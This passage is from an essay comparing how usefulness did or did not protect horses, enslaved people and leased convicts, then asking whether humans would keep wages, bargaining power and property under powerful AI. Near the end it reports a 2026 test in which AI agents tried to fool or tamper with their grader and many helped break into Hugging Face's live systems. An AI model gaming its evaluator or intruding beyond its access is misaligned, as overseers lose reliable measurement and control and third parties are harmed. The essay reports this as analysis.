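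The later laws track how visible animals were better than how useful they were. A pit pony was as necessary to its owner as a cab horse, but the cab horse worked in front of people who might pity it. The 1822 Act covered the pony on paper, yet a stranger could not come across it and swear a complaint within ten days. Hens became more useful than ever after 1945, and the intensive farming that made them so productive also moved them into sheds where few people saw them. The public took little interest until campaigners brought out photographs. The usefulness of hens and pigs also gave egg and pork producers a reason to pay lobbyists.

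In 1958 the US Congress required slaughterhouses that sold meat to the federal government to stun cattle, pigs, sheep and horses before killing them, and in 1978 it extended the rule to all federally inspected slaughterhouses. Neither law covers chickens, although Americans now kill more than nine billion of them a year.

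## Did being valuable protect enslaved and other unfree people?

Animals depended on reformers to complain for them, but enslaved people could describe their own treatment, organise and plan escapes. Many were skilled workers, and owners often paid far more for them than for a horse. If these abilities make usefulness a more reliable protection for humans than for animals, it should have protected enslaved people.

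Slaveholders said that being valuable protected enslaved people. In the 1760s John Pinney, who owned a sugar plantation on the Caribbean island of Nevis, told his managers that his "slaves and stock" were "the sinews of a Plantation" and must have their particular care (Discovering Bristol, *The plantation economy*). He gave the same reason for looking after the people as for the cattle, a century before Butler applied it to machines.

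By 1839 this defence was so familiar in America that the abolitionist Theodore Dwight Weld included it among the objections he answered in *American Slavery As It Is*. He replied that it is also in a drunkard's interest to stop drinking, and that people often sacrifice their interests to temper or impulse. He also listed slaves whom an owner had no financial reason to treat well, including the old, the incurably ill and those hired out to somebody else. He distrusted owners' own accounts because, he argued, a man who regards people as property will call their treatment good if it would be good enough for property.

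Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, saw how human abilities could make an owner's self-interest more dangerous. His *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) describes an overseer who shot a man named Denby for refusing to come out of a creek, where he had run to escape a whipping. The overseer's excuse was that others would have copied Denby if he had let him live. Owners don't shoot a healthy horse to frighten the other horses, but people learn from what happens to others, so a slaveholder might think he gained more from the other workers' fear than he lost by killing a valuable one.

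Douglass also learned, as a boy in Baltimore, why owners feared an educated slave. The woman he lived with began teaching him to read, but her husband stopped the lessons, saying that a slave who could read would become unmanageable and of no value to his master.

### When Britain ended the slave trade

If the replacement-cost argument is right, planters would take better care of their enslaved workers once they could no longer buy new ones. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade from Africa to its Caribbean colonies is close to a test of this.

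Before Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters had a steady supply of enslaved Africans. One in three newly imported Africans died within three years, according to Discovering Bristol, and it generally cost owners less to work people to death and import more than to look after them. Paton (2007), in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, points out that planters paid more for men than for women, although a woman's children would also belong to her owner. They evidently preferred to buy adults rather than pay to raise children. Thomas Thistlewood, a planter in Jamaica, recorded 121 live births in his diaries over 37 years. At least 51 of these children died before they were seven, and only 15 definitely reached that age.

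Abolitionists hoped that ending the slave trade would force owners to treat people better. Planters began to change their methods even before the ban. In *Home-grown Slaves*, Turner (2011) traces their efforts to raise birth rates in Jamaica to the years after 1788, when the trade first came under political attack. Some Caribbean estates paid a mother when her baby had survived for a month. A 1798 law in the Leeward Islands limited women to light work from the fifth month of pregnancy, though managers did not always obey it. From 1792 Jamaica exempted women with six living children from hard labour, but few women had that many.

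Because owners now wanted more births, they also had a reason to interfere in women's lives. The Leeward Islands law made planters gather their workers and have each person in a relationship choose one partner. Managers pressed mothers to wean their babies at about a year rather than two, hoping they would conceive again sooner. The women resisted, and most seem to have succeeded.

Between 1800 and 1834, Jamaica's exports fell slightly while its enslaved population fell by more. Planters had adopted few new techniques, so Paton concludes that they were driving each worker harder. More than two million Africans had arrived in the British Caribbean, but only about 700,000 people were there to be freed in 1834. In Paton's view, the need to produce each season's sugar always outweighed the longer-term interest in keeping workers healthy. Many estates were in debt, and owners could see that slavery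 might soon end, which gave them less reason to protect workers' long-term health.

Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, argues that planters deliberately improved conditions for enslaved people. He studied the heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period, both in absolute terms and relative to those born in Africa. People from towns were overrepresented among the prisoners, so Ward checked the pattern against records from estates and other islands.

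His evidence and Paton's are at least partly compatible. An adult's height mostly reflects food and illness in childhood, so taller adults suggest that planters were feeding children better. Their height doesn't show how hard they had to work as adults.

Planters fought attempts to make better treatment compulsory. By 1815 abolitionists wanted Parliament to reform the slave laws and to monitor the slave population by registering every slave. Owners protested that such interference would ruin them, according to Thierens (2009) in *History This Week No*. John Gladstone, a wealthy planter who lived in Britain, supported reform to protect his investment. Burnard and Candlin, in *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery*, call him a rare case, since planters living in the colonies firmly opposed any change.

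Planters' behaviour after 1834 suggests that some enslaved mothers had received lighter work because they were raising future workers for the planters. In 1834 Britain turned enslaved adults into "apprentices", who still owed their former owners labour, but it freed children under six and any born later, so a planter no longer gained a worker when a woman raised a child. Many planters then tried to send mothers with large families back to the cane fields. In 1836 Eliza Hall, a Jamaican mother of ten, repeatedly refused to go. A magistrate sentenced her to fourteen days' hard labour, with two spells on the treadmill each day.

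### Feeding the workers

Among enslaved people in the United States, births outnumbered deaths. Ships brought about 400,000 Africans to what became the United States, and nearly four million people were enslaved there in 1860. Slavery's defenders cited this growth as proof of good treatment, much as Leslie Stephen cited the number of pigs.

Height records give a better idea of how enslaved people lived. After the United States banned slave imports in 1808, captains carrying slaves between American ports had to list each slave's height, to help officials detect people smuggled in from abroad. *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel, 1986) combined heights with death records and found that nutrition varied most by age. Working adults were "remarkably well fed", but young children were extremely badly nourished. Nearly half of enslaved children died before age five, about twice the share in the whole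 American population.

Enslaved children were harmed even before birth. In *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (1985), Steckel calculated that enslaved newborns weighed an average of about 5.1 pounds, similar to newborns in the poorest countries in the mid-twentieth century. His *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* attributes the low weight partly to the work pregnant women did during planting, hoeing and harvest. Babies also received starchy food soon after birth, often in dirty conditions.

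Enslaved children grew faster once they started working, at around ten, and began to eat more like adults. Frederick Douglass's memories of a Maryland plantation fit this pattern. Working men and women each received eight pounds of pork and a bushel of corn meal a month. Children too young for the fields ate corn mush from a trough and were given two shirts a year but no shoes or trousers.

So owners fed their workers much as they fed their horses, in return for work. It is less clear that they had calculated the cost of neglecting children. Each death lost an owner a future worker, and neither owners nor doctors knew much about feeding babies. But letting a pregnant woman rest at harvest cost money immediately, and her child would not earn the owner anything for years. Underfeeding children may have been profitable even with so many deaths, because the survivors could catch up on much of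 their growth later.

The shipping records may overstate this late growth if traders picked the tallest teenagers to sell. That would not explain why the young children were so small, or why so many died on plantations.

### The dispute over *Time on the Cross*

The best-known modern argument that owners' self-interest protected enslaved people is *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. They argued that slave plantations were more efficient than free farms and that owners, as competent businessmen, kept their workers in fairly good material condition. Most economic historians now accept a qualified version of the efficiency claim. The claim about material condition fits Steckel's findings on adult workers but not those on children.

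Critics also attacked Fogel and Engerman's treatment of punishment. The pair counted 160 whippings over two years in the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, and reported this as 0.7 per worker per year. The historian Herbert Gutman pointed out that this meant someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days. Gutman's figure is more informative here because owners whipped people partly to frighten everyone else, so the average per person understates how much whipping affected daily life.

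### Convicts whom nobody owned

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 except as punishment for a crime. Southern states used this exception to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railways and plantations. A company that leased a prisoner paid a fee for his labour but lost no purchase price if he died.

Georgia's first convict lease, in 1868, supplied 100 prisoners for a year for $2,500, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *The New South and the New Slavery*. That was $25 a man, when a healthy young enslaved man had often sold for over $1,000 before the war. Even owners who hired slaves out to mines and steamboats had usually kept a financial stake in their survival. Many insured them, but insurers generally covered only part of a slave's price so that the owner would still lose money if the slave died.

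A southern delegate told a charities conference in 1883 that before the war a man could afford to take care of a good slave, but nobody owned the convicts: "One dies, get another." Matthew Mancini used his words as the title of a history of convict leasing. In a review of the book, Brinkley (1999) reports that Alabama's leased convicts died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states that did not lease them, and that a quarter of the Black convicts on lease died in 1873.

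In Texas in 1879 and 1880, about 5 per cent of the convicts building railways or working on plantations died each year. In the wood-cutting camps, deaths over the two years came to more than half the average number of men held there. Before the Civil War, enslaved adults of working age probably died at a rate of 1 to 2 per cent a year. The comparison isn't exact, because most enslaved adults worked in fields rather than mines or camps, and many convicts arrived already ill from filthy jails. But we would expect a gap this large if an owner's stake in a worker's survival gave the worker some protection.

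Alabama also had two groups of leased prisoners with different amounts of official protection. State inspectors visited the men convicted of felonies and reduced their workloads and punishments. County prisoners, mostly convicted of minor offences, had much less protection. The death rates in the table are estimates based on 1896 figures from the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*.

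| Prisoners in the mines | Number in 1896 | Deaths in the previous two years | Rough yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1,710 | 233 | 7% |
| County | 745 | 181 | 12% |

The rates are approximate because the number of prisoners changed during those two years, and the encyclopedia elsewhere puts the state rate at 4 to 5 per cent. The groups also worked in different mines. Even so, inspection probably saved lives. The companies had just as much use for the county men as for the state men.

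Under convict leasing, being good at the job could make a prisoner's situation worse. Mine officials often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners. Alabama had its own reason to tolerate leasing, which brought in 73 per cent of the state's revenue in 1898, by Brinkley's account.

Cheap convict labor also weakened free miners' position. In Tennessee, the pay for a ton of coal fell from $1.25 to $0.50 wherever companies brought in convicts, and the largest company admitted that it used them mainly to break strikes.

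Newspapers in every leasing state exposed the abuses within two years, but Brinkley thinks leasing ended mostly because political reform opened the contracts to competition, and companies bid up the price until convicts cost as much as free workers. The higher price gave companies a reason to stop using convicts, but the prisoners gained little because states put them to work on chain gangs instead.

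### The old and the sick

Cato advised Roman farmers to sell their old slaves along with their worn-out oxen. In 1752, Maryland forbade owners to free slaves who were too old or infirm to support themselves. Its legislators evidently knew that some owners could not find buyers for such slaves. Without the law, an owner could abandon these slaves by freeing them and present it as generosity.

Douglass's cousin Henny had burned her hands so badly as a child that she could do little work. Their owner, Thomas Auld, whipped her repeatedly. He gave her to his sister, who did not want to keep her, and he finally "set her adrift to take care of herself". Douglass thought Auld was cruel to her because she cost him money and earned him nothing.

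Douglass also accused Auld of turning his grandmother out "like an old horse" to die in the woods, after she had served the family all her life. Douglass later learned that Auld had never owned her and had taken her in after reading the account of her condition. Auld could not have expected any useful work from her, so he acted out of shame or pity, and this helped her more than her lifetime of work had.

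Not everyone who grew old in slavery shared her experience. Many old people still minded children or tended gardens, and some owners supported them out of custom or affection. Alabama's mining companies, which had no such ties to their prisoners, often sent the sick and dying home.

### When pain doesn't work

If human abilities protected anyone, they should have protected people whose work an owner could not get by force. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, bases a theory on the difference between effort and care. An overseer can see how fast a man digs, and fear will make the man dig faster. But fear also makes people clumsy and resentful, and a resentful craftsman can ruin expensive material without anyone noticing. Fenoaltea therefore expects owners to use pain for work that mainly needs effort and rewards for work that mainly needs care.

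This fits gang labour on sugar plantations. The National Humanities Center describes how planters split the work into simple tasks that field hands did in step, under a driver with a whip. The theory can also explain why owners freed slaves more often in some trades than in others, since the prospect of freedom is a strong reward where good work is hard to enforce.

Douglass received a reward of this kind. By 1838 he was a skilled caulker, sealing the seams of ships in Baltimore. Hugh Auld, Thomas's brother, let him find his own jobs and keep what he earned beyond three dollars a week, provided he paid for his own food, clothes and tools. When Douglass was late with a payment after a weekend away, Auld ended the arrangement. Douglass had gained some freedom of movement through his skill, but Auld could still take it away. Douglass escaped to New York a few weeks later.

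Employers could also combine pain and reward. Alabama's convict miners could earn cash for coal beyond their daily quota, but guards whipped men who fell short. Mining took skill, but the company could measure each man's output by weighing his coal.

### Being able to leave

An *outside option* is what someone can fall back on if they refuse the terms offered, such as another job, a plot of land or a town to run to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, use a mathematical model to show why it matters so much. An employer offers a worker payment for success and punishment for failure. He can also spend money on "guns", meaning guards, hunters of runaways or friendly courts, which make leaving more costly. If the worker's outside option is worth *u*, and coercion takes *g* away from it, she will accept any terms worth at least:

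*u* − *g*

Coercion saves an employer money only when he would otherwise have had to pay the worker. Suppose he pays her a bonus after a good harvest, and spending 3 on guards would let him cut the bonus by 5. If her effort produces a good harvest four times in ten, the guards save him 2 on average, which is less than they cost, so he doesn't hire them. If she works harder and gets a good harvest eight times in ten, they save him 4 on average, so he hires them. The more effort an employer wants, the more he gains from coercion.

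Greater demand for labour can therefore hurt a coerced worker. When the price of the crop rises, her effort is worth more, so the employer uses more force to get more of it. For the same reason, she is worse off with a more productive employer, whereas a free worker would usually share in the gains. Better options elsewhere help the coerced worker in two ways. The employer has to offer her better terms, and because her effort now costs him more, he settles for less of it and has less to gain from coercion.

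When workers become scarce, the price of what they produce can rise, and so can the quality of their alternatives. After plague killed much of Europe's population, serfs in the west could more easily leave for towns, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, landlords later tightened serfdom as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this was because scarcity there raised crop prices more than it improved the serfs' alternatives. So whether being needed helped serfs depended on whether they had somewhere else to go.

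The model also implies that a market in slaves makes enslaved people worse off, because it moves them to more productive owners, who coerce them more. A high price gave owners more reason to sell a person. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older American states to the cotton country, often splitting up families. Douglass's 1845 autobiography, excerpted by Information Wanted, describes how appraisers valued everyone enslaved on an estate after the owner's death, "ranked with horses, sheep, and swine", so that the heirs could divide them up.

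The model covers a single round of work, so it leaves out an owner's interest in keeping someone healthy for later years. It still helps with the argument over *Time on the Cross*. Coerced workers can be productive and receive food and goods worth nearly as much as a free labourer's pay, and still be much worse off. What freed families in the South chose after emancipation is better evidence of what they wanted than a list of rations. They worked fewer hours and sent fewer family members to the fields, although this lowered their income.

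There is also evidence from less extreme coercion. Until 1875, British workers could go to prison for breaking a contract with their employer. INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor* describes research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman showing that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose, which is when those workers could have earned more elsewhere.

An employer acting alone can rarely close off a worker's alternatives. As *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* notes, large slave systems need a state that will capture runaways and put down revolts. After slavery ended, Caribbean planters still used governments to evict or jail people who farmed small plots without permission. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, followed fourteen sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913. Where the planters lost power, fewer people went to prison and farm wages rose,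 even though the estates employed fewer workers.

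## Are humans in the same position as the horse?

Enslaved people and leased convicts had skills that others wanted, but they could not refuse to work. Suppose humans under powerful AI can refuse, and that AIs respect property, honour contracts and hire people only on terms those people accept. The horse is still a worrying precedent, because engines replaced horses by doing the same work for less, and would have done so even if every owner had been kind. The question is whether humans in such a world could still earn their *subsistence cost*, the least it takes to keep a worker alive and able to work.

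### A useful task for everyone

Economists often answer this question with the idea of *comparative advantage*. Whoever gives up least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does every task better. In this invented example, an AI and a human can each spend an hour designing machine parts or cleaning rooms.

| | Designs per hour | Rooms per hour | Designs given up per room |
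|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is far better than the human at both cleaning and design, but it could make five designs in the time it takes to clean one room. If the human cleans two rooms in an hour, she saves the AI six minutes, enough for ten more designs. The AI's owner gains by hiring her for anything less than the value of ten designs an hour. She could have made only one design in that hour, so she gains from any wage above the value of one design.

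If a design sells for $1, she can earn up to $10 an hour. Suppose she needs to earn $3 an hour to stay alive. Then companies build many more AIs, and the price of a design falls to 10 cents. The numbers in the table haven't changed and she still has the comparative advantage in cleaning, but nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour, so she can't live on her work even though it is still useful. She could live on that wage if food had become cheaper just as fast, but food takes land, which AI companies can't copy.

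Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which all of Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs after the internal combustion engine arrived. But that wage would not have paid for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

Even the guarantee of a useful task depends on simplifying assumptions. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs made up of several steps and shows that, because of the steps before and after, the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI no matter how large the human's advantage on it. For example, a firm whose AI does the first and third steps might not want to stop and brief a person for the second. In an interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future production may suit AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't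 read. One of his guests, Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI, agreed that a human in the middle could slow down the whole process or lower the quality of the product.

### Tabarrok's three differences

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) accepts that high wages aren't guaranteed but thinks humans are unlikely to share the horse's fate. His first reason is that humans and AIs are imperfect substitutes, meaning that the number of people an AI can replace varies by task. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people and AIs can specialise, and each person produces more when there are more AIs. Tabarrok thinks horses couldn't specialise in this way because engines were about a hundred times better at everything.

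The history of American farms doesn't support this. For years farmers used tractors for heavy work and horses for light work, much as comparative advantage would predict. Horses still lost much of their value, and later tractors took over the light work too. Being an imperfect substitute gave horses a few more decades of work. Tabarrok himself notes that people could produce more while the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises.

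His second reason is that people can use new technology, such as tractors, and horses can't. Food is much cheaper than it used to be, but farmers still make a living because each of them now grows far more of it. This difference is real, but only one of degree. Better vans and roads made London's brewery horses more productive too, and the brewers responded by keeping fewer of them. Humans can also learn new trades, as Tabarrok stresses. But investors may buy machines that run themselves instead of tools for people if those machines pay better.

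The third reason is that humans own the AIs, whereas horses did not own tractors or decide what the tractors' owners bought. When engines made people richer, they spent most of the extra money on things horses could not provide. Tabarrok expects the owners of AIs to spend much of theirs on things other people provide. He points out that Google made office workers more productive, and that they spend the gains on restaurants and health care.

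He also describes how his argument could fail. In the worst case he considers, fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could take many jobs without making society much richer.

### Barnett's model

Tabarrok was partly answering Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can replace humans in all work, including physical work and any new jobs. Building more AIs is then like adding more workers. He uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

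*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ

*L* is the number of workers, human or AI, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market an employer pays a worker what one extra worker adds to output:

wage = *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ

Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as *L* grows, unless *A* or *K* grows enough to make up for it. The table uses invented values to show what happens if AIs increase the workforce a thousandfold. In every row *a* is 0.6, and *b* is 0.4 except where land is fixed. There *b* is 0.3, so that labour and capital together have decreasing returns.

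| What else changes | New wage, as share of old |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold, and nothing else is scarce | 100% |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold, but land is fixed | 50% |
| The same, and technology doubles output | 100% |

Barnett thinks something like the first row could happen for a while, because companies can add computing power much faster than anyone can double the railway network. But AIs would also speed up construction and research, so he considers it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technological progress must therefore slow down at some point, and after that the shortage of land and energy would push wages down.

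In a world with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. With AIs, wages can stay below that level, because AIs keep working as long as someone can pay for their energy. Their owners may also want the land that people need for food. Something similar happened to horses when farmers found a more profitable use for the land that had grown horse feed.

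Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. He and Tabarrok disagree less than their titles suggest, because both could be right at different times, a few decades apart. Tabarrok's account fits if AIs remain much better at some tasks than others and new technology keeps relieving shortages. Barnett's fits if AIs become able to do everything and some essential resource runs short.

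### The price of a human hour

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that once AGI exists and computing power is plentiful, nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. In the cleaning example, an hour of human work is worth six minutes of AI time. Restrepo expects AIs to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as energy and science. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely with people, but the same limit applies to their pay.

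In Restrepo's model, the share of national income that goes to wages falls towards zero as computing power grows, but he proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. In a competitive economy, this can't raise total output, so what they produce there can't be worth more than the wages they gave up. Workers as a whole must therefore earn at least as much as they did before AI.

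The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land, and its members would have to bid for it against AI companies. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, people's combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would be fine for a family that owns a farm, but tenants, like the farm horses that lived off millions of acres, own none of the land they depend on, and they could end up with lower wages and higher rents.

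It is hard to predict how low the ceiling on pay will be. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, based on tests of mathematics, science and games. If the same happened to cleaning, a ceiling of $1 an hour would drop to 8 cents in a year. But Patel points out that one widely used AI chip, the H100, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have made its time more valuable. Both trends fit Restrepo's theory, in which the ceiling falls as a task needs less computing each year but rises if each unit of computing becomes worth more.

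Copying also removes the extra pay that experts get for being scarce. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that expertise can raise people's wages because human abilities are fixed, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy a skilled AI. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million leading AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on more efficient open models.

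In other models, workers' prospects depend on the kind of worker and on whether automation is complete. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls with the price of AI, while those who build AI or work well alongside it gain faster than the economy grows. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive as automation approaches completion, if people's tools improve enough or capital builds up fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that humans will keep an advantage mainly in physical work and in things that are hard to measure, but describes even this advantage as "provisional" because AIs are getting better at measuring and simulating the world.

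Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the share of American income going to workers fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, though some economists attribute this to changes in accounting. In the paper's model, further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share again. Subsistence depends on wages, since people use them to buy food, but labour's share is a better guide to who will have economic power.

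### Will people still pay for people?

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and Patel's other guest, thinks people differ from horses in another way. Passengers didn't mind what pulled the carriage as long as they arrived, but many people want a human doctor to give them a diagnosis, even if software has done everything else. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people offered much more real money for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but their offers for the AI-made print didn't change.

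This could support a great many jobs. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) uses a simple model to show that even a mild taste for human-made things can keep labour's share of income high. If machines make everything else so plentiful that people hardly want more of it, they will spend their extra money on things humans provide, such as concerts.

The essay nonetheless predicts that labour's share will fall in the long run, because inventors will keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people bought new inventions such as cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi may not want a human driver even for free. In the United States,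 arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of the economy.

Some horses survived on this kind of demand because people enjoy riding them, but far fewer than when people needed them for work. The comparison is imperfect because horse owners decide how many horses to breed, and nobody decides that for humans. Still, a taste for human company can support human wages only while humans have the money to pay for it. Patel observes that people would buy things from the machines, which would have no reason to buy a coffee from a human barista.

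### Living without wages

Unlike a horse, which depended on its owner's kindness once it had no work, a person without work may have savings, a house or a pension. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much richer. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have reason to describe it favourably.

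Their best historical example is child labour. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and banned most of the jobs. Children became less useful as workers and their lives improved. But they had parents who loved them and laws that adults passed on their behalf. Horses mostly lacked such protections, which didn't depend on usefulness, when their work ended.

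The essay's other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. In the comparison, humanity corresponds to the citizens, and trillions of AIs and robots to the migrants. But Qatar's citizens live well because they control the state and the migrants do not. The comparison assumes that humans would still control workers who vastly outnumbered them and could do everything better.

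Imas is uneasy about relying on government payments, even from a human government. If people could no longer earn income from their labour and lived on a government cheque, their basic needs would depend on whoever held office, which he calls "really dangerous". Giving people shares in companies would reduce this danger, because they would own the shares as property. But Imas notes that shares would pay off too slowly to help in a sudden wave of layoffs, and that it is hard to know which companies to choose. He expects governments to combine several schemes.

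### Talking, promising and refusing

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks or digging tunnels. A million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day, and Grace guesses that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may not remember a promise for five minutes.

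AIs and humans can talk to each other, so this obstacle doesn't apply. Grace adds that even a creature with no skills has something to offer if it can understand a warning, because it can agree to get out of the way. But she also thinks humans are worse placed than ants in one respect, because AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans do, whereas ants can do many things we can't.

Grace is right that trade needs communication, but communication isn't enough. A cab driver used it to direct his horse, telling it where to go and how fast. Enslaved people could negotiate, but no court would have held Hugh Auld to his arrangement with Frederick Douglass when he cancelled it.

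Refusing to work gives people bargaining power only if the other side loses something when they refuse. The horse influenza of 1872 brought Philadelphia to a halt, but a city full of trucks would have carried on. Workers on strike can win higher pay because their employers need them back. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". People could still turn down a job, and anyone with land or savings could live without it, but their refusal would give the other side no reason to offer more.

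People could still have political power after losing this bargaining power, because a citizen's vote counts the same whether or not anyone wants to hire her. Voters could tax the owners of AIs and share out the money. But officials, judges and police have to carry out what voters decide. Trammell thinks that reserving such jobs for humans is probably "transitional", because countries that let AIs do more of the governing may outcompete the others. If he is right, a human majority would eventually depend on AIs to carry out its decisions.

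### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. Hume thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice. They could keep their possessions only with our permission.

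Hume thought justice exists because it is useful to people who are roughly equal and have to live together. Rules of property spare them endless fights, but a party that can easily take whatever it likes gains nothing from such rules. He added that this is plainly the position of humans towards animals. In his account, the horse lacks justice because it is powerless. Learning to speak would not have helped it much, since his imaginary creatures are already rational and still lack justice.

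Many people reject this as a theory of what is right because it seems to imply that nobody owes justice to a baby or to someone too ill ever to fight back. Even if Hume is wrong about what the weak deserve, he can still be right that self-interest gives the strong little reason to respect the property of the weak. Babies are safe mainly because adults care about them and have made laws to protect them.

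His own examples show how hard it is to know when a gap in power is that large. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves so far above the Indians of the Americas that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, toward them. He also thought that men in every country were strong enough, when united, to subjugate women, but that women could usually break up this alliance by winning over individual men. The weaker side can still have influence if the stronger side is divided and some of its members care about them.

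Humans could keep some influence in this way if there were many AIs with different aims, or if people still controlled some of them. As the gap grew, humans could still talk, but striking would give them no leverage once AIs could do their work. Property and votes could last much longer because neither depends on being useful, but courts and officials would have to uphold them against a much stronger party. Even with title deeds and bank accounts, people could hold their property, in Hume's sense, only by the AIs' permission. Economic models in which AIs respect property assume that permission.

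## Would a powerful AI need humans, and would the need make it kind?

If a powerful AI ignored property rights, people could not rely on their savings or land. The AI might still look after people because it needed them, as Butler expected of his machines. How much this need would protect them depends on what the AI would lose if humans disappeared. In late 2026 it would lose everything, because no AI can yet keep itself running.

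### What AI still needs people for

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, this would require robots to maintain the power grid and data centers. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

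People do nearly all of this now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Lee points out that the jobs are scattered across the world. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Much of the knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

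The need for builders has already raised some people's pay. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that American contractors who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November, while those who work on houses lost 27,800. In early 2026, pay was rising by 6.7 per cent a year at electrical contractors outside housing and by 2.6 per cent at those that wire homes. Data-centre developers also pay for travel, meals and lodging, because wages are small compared with what they expect to earn by opening sooner. Being useful has helped these electricians, but they can also refuse the job and wire a house instead.

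AI systems also need permission to run. Lo and Zhao note that humans still have much influence over which systems companies deploy, fund and copy. That influence is incomplete. They describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

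Companies are trying to reduce their need for human physical labour. Meta is testing robots that restart equipment and handle network connections in its data centres, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, and one worker there fears that they could take over 80 per cent of the work. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, which is very few compared with tens of millions of people.

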